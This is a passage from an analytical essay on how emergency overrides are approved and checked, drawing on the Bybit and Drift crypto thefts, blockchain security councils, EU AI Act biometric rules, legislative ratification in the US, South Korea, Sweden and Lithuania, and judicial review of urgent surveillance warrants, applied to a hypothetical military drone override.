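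The nursing studies all concern honest mistakes, in which the nurse who gives the wrong dose isn't trying to deceive the colleague who checks it, so they apply most directly to careless users.

### Three valid signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves used deception alone to take about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a multisig wallet made by Safe. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the transaction that gave the thieves control had valid signatures from three of the six signers.

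Bybit's signers believed they were approving a routine transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers deceived them. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to add code to the web page on which customers approved transactions. The code acted only when one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer from the targeted wallet. It saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's device. After the signer approved, the code restored the original transfer's details and attached the new signature to them, so the next signer would also see an ordinary transfer.

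The substituted transaction made the wallet run a small program, written by the attackers, that moved no money but changed one stored address. The wallet loaded its rules from that address, including the three-signature rule. Once the address pointed to the attackers' code, they could empty the wallet without anyone else's approval.

The wallet had counted the signatures correctly. But Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised web page, so the attackers needed one deception instead of three. In the arithmetic above, this is part of the 2% shared risk, not the 5% risk for each person, so requiring all six signatures might have made no difference.

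Each signer approved the transaction on a separate hardware device, which holds the key and may show what it is about to sign. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Communications of the ACM that the signers had not verified the full details on their devices. Doing so would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues compare the two requests as a signer might have seen them, and both consist largely of long strings of characters. The most important difference was an operation code of 1 where a normal transfer has 0, and Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction with a 1 the month before. Bybit's AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft either.

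Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so that devices can display each request in readable form. They also suggest an internal service that compares every transaction with fixed policies. A drone override could adopt both ideas. Each officer would approve the override on a device from a different supplier than the commander's console. The device would display the permitted area and expiry time in plain words, and would refuse to sign anything that changed the approval rules. Bybit's signers were doing routine work with no deadline, whereas officers would have less time to study the screen during an attack.

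### Emergency councils in digital finance

Bybit's wallet was for ordinary business, but digital finance also has many emergency overrides. A protocol here is a program that holds users' money and follows fixed rules on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The rules are supposed to bind everyone, but a thief may find a flaw in them, so many protocols let a small group, often called a security council, pause the program or freeze stolen money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes.

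One classification sorts overrides by how much they affect and by who can trigger them, which may be a fixed set of key holders, a council with a defined mandate or a full vote. The rationale is that a few key holders can act fastest but arouse the most suspicion, while a vote has more legitimacy but may come too late. In 705 recorded incidents, the time taken to contain an attack varied systematically with who held the authority. Overrides aimed at particular accounts or features succeeded at least as often as those that stopped a whole protocol or network, and were slightly faster at the median.

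That is encouraging for confining the drone override to a small area. But defenders choose their response after seeing the attack, so narrow overrides may have been used in easier cases. The incidents also show how well overrides stop thieves, but not how often the people in charge abuse them.

#### Arbitrum's nine signatures

The security council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, can act when nine of its twelve members sign. Under the formula above, with the same invented probabilities, the chance that at least nine members are corruptible would be less than one in a billion, and at least nine would be reachable about 97% of the time. A 2% shared risk would raise the chance of misuse back to 2%.

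In April 2026 thieves stole about $292 million from another project, Kelp DAO, and some of the money ended up on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze about 30,766 ETH (Ethereum's currency). This was roughly a quarter of the stolen money. The notice dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but it must have happened on 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on 21 April. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) quotes Arbitrum's statement that law enforcement had given the council information about the thieves' identity.

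To freeze the thief's money, the council temporarily replaced part of the system with a version that could impersonate any sender. It used this version to move the money to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, then restored the original. The council could act quickly, but it could not decide alone what happened to the money afterwards. The drone override could separate its powers in the same way, with officers able to order a temporary measure and a slower body deciding anything permanent. This suits surveillance better than force, because a missile strike cannot be reversed.

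Several users who welcomed the rescue were uneasy about the power the council had used. On Arbitrum's forum, Robby Greenfield noted that the technique was not limited to recovering stolen money. Nine council members could have used it to take anyone's funds. Other users asked the council to publish criteria for emergencies, say who can request an action, and report on each action afterward. The case shows that a council with a high approval threshold can still respond usefully within a few days. It does not show whether nine members would refuse a bad request, because hardly anyone wanted the thief to keep the money.

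#### Drift's two signatures

Three weeks earlier, attackers had used the powers of Drift's security council against Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain that the council was supposed to protect. Any two of the council's five members could act. In the table above, a 2-of-5 rule is about 20 times easier to misuse than a 3-of-5 when approvers are independent.

Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over administrative control. A normal Solana transaction expires after about 90 seconds, but these used durable nonces, a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. The attackers could therefore collect the signatures quietly and use them when they were ready. They used them on 1 April 2026, and QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that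 they emptied the vaults in less than 12 minutes.

Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). *Op risk data*, a column on financial losses, gives $295.7 million, about half of Drift's assets. According to the column, Drift blamed a North Korean group with "medium-high confidence" and traced the preparations to the previous autumn.

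A higher threshold would have forced the attackers to deceive more people, and they had months to try. An expiry time on each signature would probably have been a better defence, because the attackers would have needed both members to sign within a minute or two of each other. For the drones, an officer's approval should name a single override and lapse within minutes. Otherwise a commander could collect approvals during an exercise and use them a year later.

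Drift's council could also hand over control of the whole platform as easily as it could respond to an emergency. Freezing money is urgent, but control of the platform seldom needs to change quickly. If every change of control had required a two-day wait and an alert to all five members, the other three would have had a chance to object. The drone officers likewise need to authorize a strike quickly, but replacing an officer or lowering the threshold can wait.

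### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require two-person confirmation for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a watchlist. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In the terms used here, this is an agreement rule between the software and two people.

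The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Police sometimes have to act before a second person can look, but the exception is not limited to urgent cases. It also has no end date, so a country that relied on it fully would have a permanent exemption rather than an emergency override.

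The word "separately" makes the rule stricter than a primed check. Under *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, however, the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be operating the system, and automatic logging of their separate verifications could be enough. Two colleagues who look at the same pair of photographs might therefore satisfy the law. If the software has confused two men who look alike, both colleagues could easily make the same mistake, and if their superior wants an arrest, both may feel pressure to confirm the match.

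The rule is not yet in force, so nobody can say how well it works. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law available on EUR-Lex, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the drones.

The logs could eventually provide the missing evidence. If the second person agrees with 10,000 matches in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or that person has stopped checking. An inspector could find out which by inserting known false matches, as the nursing trial did with medicines, and counting how many the second person rejects.

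## Approval by a legislature

Officers who confirm an override work for the same armed forces as the commander, whereas legislators owe their seats to voters and some usually want the government to fail, so it is hard to control them all. But a legislature takes days to approve what three officers can confirm in minutes, so many countries let the executive act first and seek ratification afterwards.

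The executive declares an emergency, starts using the power and reports to the legislature by a deadline. The legislature then confirms, amends or ends the measure. Its judgment is limited by the information it has, and the executive usually writes the report. To decide whether the drone override should continue, a legislature would need the armoury's missile count and the raw radar data as much as the officers do.

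*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, compares 351 past and present constitutions. About nine in ten countries now have emergency provisions in their constitution. In 1950, 44% of those provisions required someone other than the person declaring the emergency to approve it, and by 2017, 56% did. The approver is most often the first or only chamber of the legislature (39%) or both chambers (19%), but in 14% of cases it is the cabinet, which may not be independent of a president. Only 36% of the constitutions surveyed for 2017 both limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature's approval to extend it, up from 19% in 1979.

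### If nobody votes

Whether an emergency measure lapses or continues if the legislature doesn't vote can matter more than the size of the majority required. The table compares five arrangements. The American rule is a proposal in a bill, and the Swedish rule takes effect in January 2027.

| Power | If the legislature does nothing | Votes that end it, if every member votes |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency, as designed in 1976 | It continues, and the president can renew it each year | 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators |
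| US national emergency now, if the president objects | The same | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| US national emergency under a proposed 30-day rule | It ends after 30 days | 218 representatives or 51 senators refusing approval |
| Martial law in South Korea in 2024 | It continues | 151 of 300 members |
| Sweden's new emergency rules | They end after a week plus a month at most | 88 of 349 members refusing approval |

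An American president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, whereas 88 members of Sweden's parliament can end their government's emergency rules.

An override that continues until a vote stops it also gives its holder a reason to keep the legislature from meeting. If the override instead lapses without a vote, the holder has to help the legislature meet and persuade it to approve the override, but an enemy could then end a country's emergency powers by bombing its parliament. A designer can reduce this risk by letting a smaller body vote when the full legislature can't, as long as that body is as independent as the legislature.

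### How American emergencies became hard to end

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been under declared emergencies for forty years, and that some 470 provisions of law gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president can still declare an emergency alone, but must name the statutory powers being used. The original act let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs simple majorities in both chambers but not the president's signature. It also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider such a vote.

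The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overrode them with a legislative veto, which lets one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by resolution. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions to end emergencies, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

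Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and in 2019 Congress twice fell short. In February, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Both chambers voted to end the emergency again in September, and Trump vetoed that resolution too. Under the 1976 design, either pair of votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, it lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021.

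Congress has successfully used the National Emergencies Act to end an emergency once, in April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it anyway.

A chamber's leaders can also stop members from voting. The act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for bringing a resolution to a vote. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no more calendar days would be counted that session for resolutions against the emergencies behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadline never arrived. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April to end the Canadian emergency, but the House did not vote until February 2026. It then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, 68 votes short of two-thirds.

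Renewal takes much less effort. The president publishes a notice and sends it to Congress before each anniversary of the emergency. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) describes a day in November 2026 when the House sat for two minutes, the Senate sat for 29 seconds and neither held a vote. That day's Congressional Record listed presidential notices continuing four emergencies, including one over Iran that began in November 1979.

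#### Reversing the default

Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it. The idea has bipartisan support but has not become law. After the November 2026 elections, Somin argued in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that Congress had an opportunity to start enacting limits. His proposals include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

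Lee's original bill exempted emergencies that a president declares only to impose economic sanctions. Without this exemption, Congress would have to vote regularly on dozens of sanctions programmes, and those votes could become a formality. But the four emergencies renewed in November 2026, which concern weapons proliferation, Nicaragua, Iran and Chinese securities, all rest mainly on economic restrictions. Such an exemption would probably have left all four under the old default.

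Presidents can also veto a bill that would change the default. Designers of the drone override should therefore decide the default before anyone uses the override and comes to depend on it.

#### A legislature that answers to one person

Votes on the Iran war in 2026, held under a different statute, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, also faced a likely veto, as well as pressure from the president on Republican senators. On 3 June the House voted to direct President Trump to end hostilities. Grisales (2026), in *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran*, called the vote mostly symbolic because Trump would probably veto any such measure that also passed the Senate. On 23 June the Senate approved a war powers resolution against the conflict for the first time (Mascaro, 2026, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*). Trump then berated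 Republican senators at a meeting in the Capitol. Senators tried to appease him by rejecting a war powers resolution in a late-night vote on 24 June, according to Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues (2026) in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*.

In July, four Republicans joined Democrats as the House again voted to direct an end to the Iran war (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026). That resolution was not legally binding (Grisales, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026). In September, the Senate narrowly rejected another resolution to halt the war (Mascaro, *Senate rejects resolution to halt the Iran war*, 2026).

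The senators were free to vote as they wished, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. But in a party whose leader can damage its members' careers, a hundred legislators may provide far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. The leader's influence is a large shared risk for threshold approval because it can sway many approvers at once. A secret ballot would make threats harder to carry out, but voters could not then hold members responsible for a war.

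Under a stricter default in the War Powers Resolution, the president must stop using the forces after 60 days, or 90 if they need time to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorizes the fighting. Presidents have disputed when this deadline applies, as Barack Obama did over Libya in 2011. In the Iran case, Congress was still voting on how to stop the war 113 days after the House's first vote. An automatic lapse restrains a president only if someone is willing and able to treat the power as expired.

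### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable national emergency, but requires the president to notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members demand an end to martial law, the president must comply. When the president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, the Assembly could demand its end only if at least 151 of the 300 members could get into the chamber to vote.

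President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 pm, although there was no war. He accused the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathizing with North Korea. He did not formally notify the Assembly, so members learned of the declaration from the news and hurried to the building. Police were closing its gates by about 10:50.

A military decree that took effect at 11 pm banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police let some members through for a while, then shut the gates again at about 11:37. Other members climbed the fence, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, who was 67. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his journey live and asked the public to come to the Assembly, and thousands did.

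Special forces began landing by helicopter shortly before midnight. At about 12:30 am soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where staff held them back with fire extinguishers and piles of furniture. Woo opened the sitting at about 12:48. Some members shouted at him to hurry, but he insisted on the correct procedure, because a flawed vote would have given Yoon a reason to ignore it.

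At about 1:01 am, two hours and 34 minutes after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, but Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4:27 am. The cabinet formally ended martial law a few minutes later.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

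#### What the vote depended on

The demand passed with 39 more votes than it needed. If the police had kept out 40 of the 190 members who got in, the Assembly could not have passed a valid demand, even if all the other 150 had voted for it. The party balance also helped, since only 18 of the 190 came from Yoon's own party and the other 172 could have passed the demand without them. A president whose party held most of the seats would have had less to fear from a vote.

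Several officers delayed their orders or did not carry them out. Soldiers and officials later testified about this in parliament and in court:

- An operations officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul withheld clearance for the helicopters because he did not know their purpose. This delayed them by about 40 minutes. Without the delay, soldiers might have been inside the building almost an hour before the sitting opened.
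- Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said that Yoon telephoned him, told him there was not yet a quorum, and ordered him to break down the door and bring out the people inside. Kwak did not have his troops do it. Yoon denied ordering him to remove members.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, said that his superior ordered him to drag members out. He told the troops on their way to support him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

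Some of these men had already obeyed part of their orders, and they had reasons to present themselves well afterwards. But armed special forces were in the building for about half an hour before the vote and did not stop it, which shows that the soldiers held back. The Constitutional Court also said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

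Ratification worked because people at several points refused, hesitated or moved slowly. If Yoon had been able to seal the grounds with drones that obeyed only him, he would not have needed Kwak or Cho. The drones would have let the members through only if their designers had ensured it, for example by programming them never to block a legislature, and if Yoon had been unable to override that rule.

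The night would have been less dangerous if martial law had lapsed by default after a day without the Assembly's approval. Yoon would then have gained no legal advantage by keeping members out. He might still have ignored the lapse, since he was already willing to send troops against the Assembly. But every officer would have known, without waiting for a vote, that the orders had no legal basis after 10:27 the next evening. The lapse could be automatic for the drones if they rejected any override credential older than three days that lacked the legislature's signature.

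In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to keep soldiers and police off its premises unless the speaker allows them in. The amendment gives a hesitant officer a clear reason to refuse an order to enter, but it cannot physically keep out an officer who is willing to break the law. Soldiers were already breaking the law in 2024, before the amendment.

### Whether the legislature can meet

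Ratification requires a legislature that can meet, but war or a coup can prevent it from meeting. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that no emergency constitution adopted before 1950 explicitly prohibited dissolving the legislature during an emergency, but by 2017, 15% of emergency constitutions did. Two countries on the Baltic Sea changed their rules on this subject in the autumn of 2026, both with Russia in mind.

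#### Sweden

On 11 November the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, amended the constitution by 322 votes to 21, as Teige reported in *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?* (2026). Under the amendment, set out in Regeringen's bill *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2025), three-quarters of the members voting will be able to give the government special powers in a serious peacetime crisis to make rules on matters that normally require a statute. If the government obviously can't wait for a vote, it may activate these powers itself and ask parliament for approval afterwards.

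Once the powers are active, and if delay would do considerable harm to important public interests, the government may make rules that no statute has authorized in advance. These rules follow the strict default. They can last for three months at most, and they lapse immediately in any of these cases:

- the government fails to submit them to the Riksdag within a week
- fewer than three-quarters of those voting approve them
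- the Riksdag does not examine them within a month of receiving them

The government may not use the powers to change the constitution or the law on Riksdag elections. *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026), the record of the Riksdag's constitutional committee (Konstitutionsutskottet), adds that the Riksdag can withdraw the powers at any time.

The automatic lapse applies to rules made without prior authorization, but the text sets no such deadline for the government's own decision to activate the powers. The government must submit that decision "as soon as possible", which leaves room for dispute over whether it did so soon enough.

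The Green Party accepted most of the reform but opposed letting the government act first. Its motion, Riise's *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:155 Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap*, argues that a minority in the Riksdag could keep the government's rules in force for a whole month by delaying a vote, and that nothing would stop a government from repeating a rejected measure. The motion also questions how much time the new power would save. In 2023 the Riksdag took two days to approve sending troops to evacuate Swedes from Sudan, while the committee that drafted the reform thought the government could make rules in one day. A day's difference could matter in a fast-moving attack on the power grid, but probably not in most epidemics.

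Repeated declarations are also a serious problem for the drone override, because a commander who can declare a new override after each rejection never has to win a vote. A rejected override should stay blocked for a fixed period unless the legislature agrees that something new has happened.

The Swedish reform also makes it easier for the Riksdag to meet, by permitting fully digital sittings in some severe situations. Digital voting would have let South Korea's members vote without climbing the fence to get past police, but a government could cut the connection, and an intruder might vote in members' names. Giving each member a signing key would make impersonation harder, but it would not stop a soldier from forcing a member to vote a certain way.

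A smaller war delegation can replace the Riksdag in war or when war threatens. Under the amendments, it will consist of the speaker and 51 elected members, and ministers will no longer be able to belong to it. If Sweden is at war, members of a foreign affairs council decide when the delegation takes over. But if the war prevents the council from meeting, the government decides, so it could choose when the delegation that is supposed to check it replaces the full parliament. This may be unavoidable after an attack on Stockholm, but nobody outside the government could then easily verify that the council was unable to meet.

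The Riksdag approved these changes in a first vote on 3 December 2025. Amending the Swedish constitution takes two votes with an election in between, so a government can't quickly rewrite the limits during a crisis, but Riise observes that the Riksdag can't quickly tighten them either.

#### Lithuania

Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, voted on 15 October 2026 to meet less often under martial law. The old rules required at least one sitting a week during mobilization or martial law (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian parliament backs new emergency meeting rules*, 2026). Supporters of the change wanted more flexibility and thought frequent gatherings could be a security risk. The minimum remains weekly during mobilization but falls to monthly under martial law, and during a regular session, sittings will take place only when the parliament's board calls them (Seimas, 2026). All 106 members who voted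 were in favour.

The change also makes it easier for the Seimas to meet. An extraordinary session called over martial law or mobilization can now continue until the next regular session, rather than for at most 15 days. Members can also raise subjects outside the original agenda, and the board can call a sitting with as little as four hours' notice. Lrytas' *Seimas apsisprendė, kaip dirbtų mobilizacijos ar karo padėties metu* (2026) reports that under martial law the Seimas will not draw up a schedule of sittings, which should make it harder for an enemy to plan an attack on a sitting.

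A parliament that gathers every week in a known building is an easy target for missiles, so the security argument is strong. But the board now decides how often members can question the government, as long as it is at least once a month. If an invader or a prime minister put pressure on the board, the other members could go several weeks without questioning the government. Letting a fixed share of members, perhaps a quarter, demand a sitting would limit this risk without requiring a published schedule.

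Similarly, soldiers who protect a legislature's building could also close it. 15min's *Seimas ėmėsi siūlymo užtikrinti aukščiausių šalies institucijų ginkluotą gynybą karo atveju* describes a Lithuanian bill that would make the army responsible for the armed defence of the country's three main state institutions in wartime. Soldiers are probably the only people who could defend the Seimas against an invasion, so they should have instructions in advance to always let members enter, and the speaker should be able to contact the guards' commander directly.

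No legislature has yet used either set of rules in a crisis. Ukraine's experience is some reassurance that parliaments can meet during an attack. Its legislators gathered in Kyiv on the morning of the Russian invasion in February 2022 and approved martial law the same day.

### What the cross-country studies found

By Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, at least 137 countries declared at least one state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If the usual chance of erosion were 4% a year, for example, it would rise to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

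In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether emergency powers help countries deal with disasters. They measured the powers with an index that combines who can declare an emergency, who must approve it, who can end it and what extra authority the executive gains. More people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave the executive more advantages, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding on rights comes closest to supporting ratification, because requiring approval makes an emergency harder to declare. But the index combines approval with other rules, so it can't show the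 effect of approval alone.

Almost every government used emergency measures at the same time during the pandemic. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed the response in more than 100 countries. They found that legislatures, courts and regional governments often remained active, for example by passing new laws or overseeing the executive, contrary to a common view that executives become practically unconstrained in an emergency. This is good evidence that legislatures can keep working in a crisis, but the survey is descriptive and doesn't estimate how much misuse they prevented. A pandemic may also be an easier case than other emergencies, because parliaments have weeks to debate, can get casualty figures from hospitals, and don't face soldiers in the chamber.

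*Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020), by the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney, reviewed the emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies and found that more than 90% had an expiry date, usually between 15 days and three months away. By June 2020 virtually all of those countries had extended their orders. Many extensions were probably justified at that stage of the pandemic, so the number of approvals can't show whether legislatures were scrutinizing the orders or merely agreeing to them.

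#### Why the correlations do not settle the cause

Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and waves of terrorism, which can themselves damage a democracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that democracy declines in 10% of crisis years and 4% of calm years, whether or not a state of emergency is in force. If two-thirds of emergency years are crisis years, compared with a tenth of other years, democracy will decline in 8% of emergency years and 4.6% of the rest. Researchers would find a 74% higher risk in emergency years, almost exactly the figure that Lührmann and Rooney reported, even though the states of emergency had no effect.

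Researchers can adjust for wars and economic slumps more easily than for a president's intentions. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as the first step. The emergency would then result from the plan as well as help carry it out, and a stricter approval rule might only lead the leader to choose another method.

Comparing constitutions has a similar problem, since countries with strict approval rules may also have stronger courts or armies that stay out of politics. A strict rule can also look worse than it is. If it deters leaders from declaring emergencies over small problems, the emergencies they do declare will be the most severe ones, which tend to have the worst outcomes.

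Bjørnskov and Voigt's data on constitutions also leave out emergency powers in ordinary statutes, such as the National Emergencies Act and the disaster law that South Africa used during the pandemic. If governments respond to a strict constitution by using a looser statute instead, a study of constitutional emergencies may count fewer emergencies even if the use of emergency powers has not fallen.

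In the two best-known recent cases, too, the outcome was the opposite of what the constitution's text alone would suggest. El Salvador's constitution has the stricter default, but a legislature loyal to the president has kept the emergency going for more than four years. South Korea's had the looser default, but a hostile legislature ended martial law in six hours. To isolate the effect of the default, researchers would also have to record who controlled the legislature, whether its members could reach the chamber and whether the army obeyed the president.

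## Approval by a court

A judge can approve or end an override without assembling a legislature, which soldiers might prevent from meeting. Judges can read secret evidence, and they are supposed to decide whether the law permits an override, regardless of whether they support the person using it. But in surveillance cases judges usually hear only the government's side, and they may depend on the government in other ways.

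In the United States, the chief justice chooses the eleven federal judges on the surveillance court, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. In Britain, current and former senior judges called judicial commissioners check warrants. But the Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also sets the budget of the commissioners' office, IPCO. IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

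### Act now, apply soon

Many surveillance laws let officials start surveillance in an emergency and ask a judge for approval soon afterwards. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the law determines what happens to the material already collected. The table compares three versions.

| | Emergency surveillance, United States | Urgent warrants, United Kingdom | Live facial recognition by police, European Union |
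|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The government tells a judge at once and applies within 7 days | The judge decides by the third working day after the warrant's issue | Police apply within 24 hours |
| Test | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and uses the phone, account or place under surveillance | Whether officials could properly conclude that the warrant was necessary and proportionate | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate for one of a few permitted purposes |
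| If the judge refuses | Surveillance ends, and strict limits apply to using the material | Surveillance stops as soon as practicable, and the judge may order officials to destroy the material | Use stops immediately, and police delete the data and results |
| If the judge does not decide | Surveillance ends after 7 days | The warrant expires after the fifth working day | The AI Act sets no end date |

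The American rule is in *§1805 Issuance of Order*, a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separate from Section 702. The attorney general must reasonably conclude that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify a court order. In 2008 Congress more than doubled the time the government has to apply, which had been 72 hours. If the court refuses the order, the government can't use the material in any court or official proceeding. It also can't use information about Americans in other ways without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves. The section does not require the government to delete the material.

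The British deadline counts only working days, so although it looks shorter, a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could wait a full week for a decision. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a refusal doesn't affect the lawfulness of the earlier interception or of anything that officials could not reasonably stop in time. For warrants to hack phones and computers, the Act also lets the commissioner authorize further hacking to end the operation, for example by removing software that officials planted on a phone. Stopping an override can itself require an action that needs permission, such as ordering a drone already in the air to return.

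The EU rule has the shortest deadline and the strictest treatment of data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a general ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with three narrow exceptions. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that national governments decide whether to allow those exceptions. Where they do, *Article 5* normally requires advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, but lets police start without it in a justified emergency. Police must then keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not apply earlier, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. That wording predates the Digital Omnibus, which added two prohibitions to Article 5 in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

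The 24-hour limit applies to the police, not the judge. If a judge took two weeks to decide, that wording would not require the police to turn the cameras off in the meantime, although national law could add a deadline. The drone override needs both a deadline for applying to the court and a time at which it lapses if the court hasn't decided.

### How often officials say it is urgent

IPCO's report for 2024 gives the latest British figures.

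| Power | Authorized in 2024 | Urgent | Refused by commissioners, urgent or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) | 1 |
| Hacking of a target's devices | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance by law enforcement, such as a microphone in a home | 203 | 9 (4.4%) | 0 |

Nearly one hacking warrant in five thus took effect before a judge had seen it. Urgent interception warrants used to be rarer. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), whose office IPCO later replaced, counted about 80 urgent warrants among 3,059, or 2.6%. In 2024 the total was almost the same, but the number of urgent warrants had more than tripled.

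That is not necessarily a sign of abuse. At the time of the earlier count, an ordinary warrant needed only a minister's signature, and a senior official signed urgent ones on the minister's instructions. A judge must now approve ordinary warrants as well, so more cases may be unable to wait for one. But the earlier grounds for urgency already included a "unique opportunity" to obtain vital intelligence, which an eager official could find in many investigations.

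IPCO has also seen urgency inflation in requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom and when but not what they said. Its staff approve most of these requests. In 2024 the office had to work with public bodies because they were labelling more and more of them "Priority 2", a grade intended only for urgent operational needs. As with the hospital overrides, people use the fast route for ordinary work, which then slows down the real emergencies.

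Figures on American emergency surveillance are harder to find. A federal statute requires reports to congressional committees on the number of emergency surveillances and how many the court later approved or denied. The Justice Department's public letter for 2025 and the courts' public report for 2024 omit these numbers, so outsiders can't tell from them whether emergency surveillance is rare.

### Why judges seldom refuse

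British commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024 across all the powers they review. Even if all eight refusals of hacking warrants concerned urgent cases, they would have refused only about 1.4% of urgent hacking warrants. Judges may be approving whatever the government submits, which critics call rubber-stamping, or officials may be fixing or dropping weak requests before filing them because they know what judges will reject.

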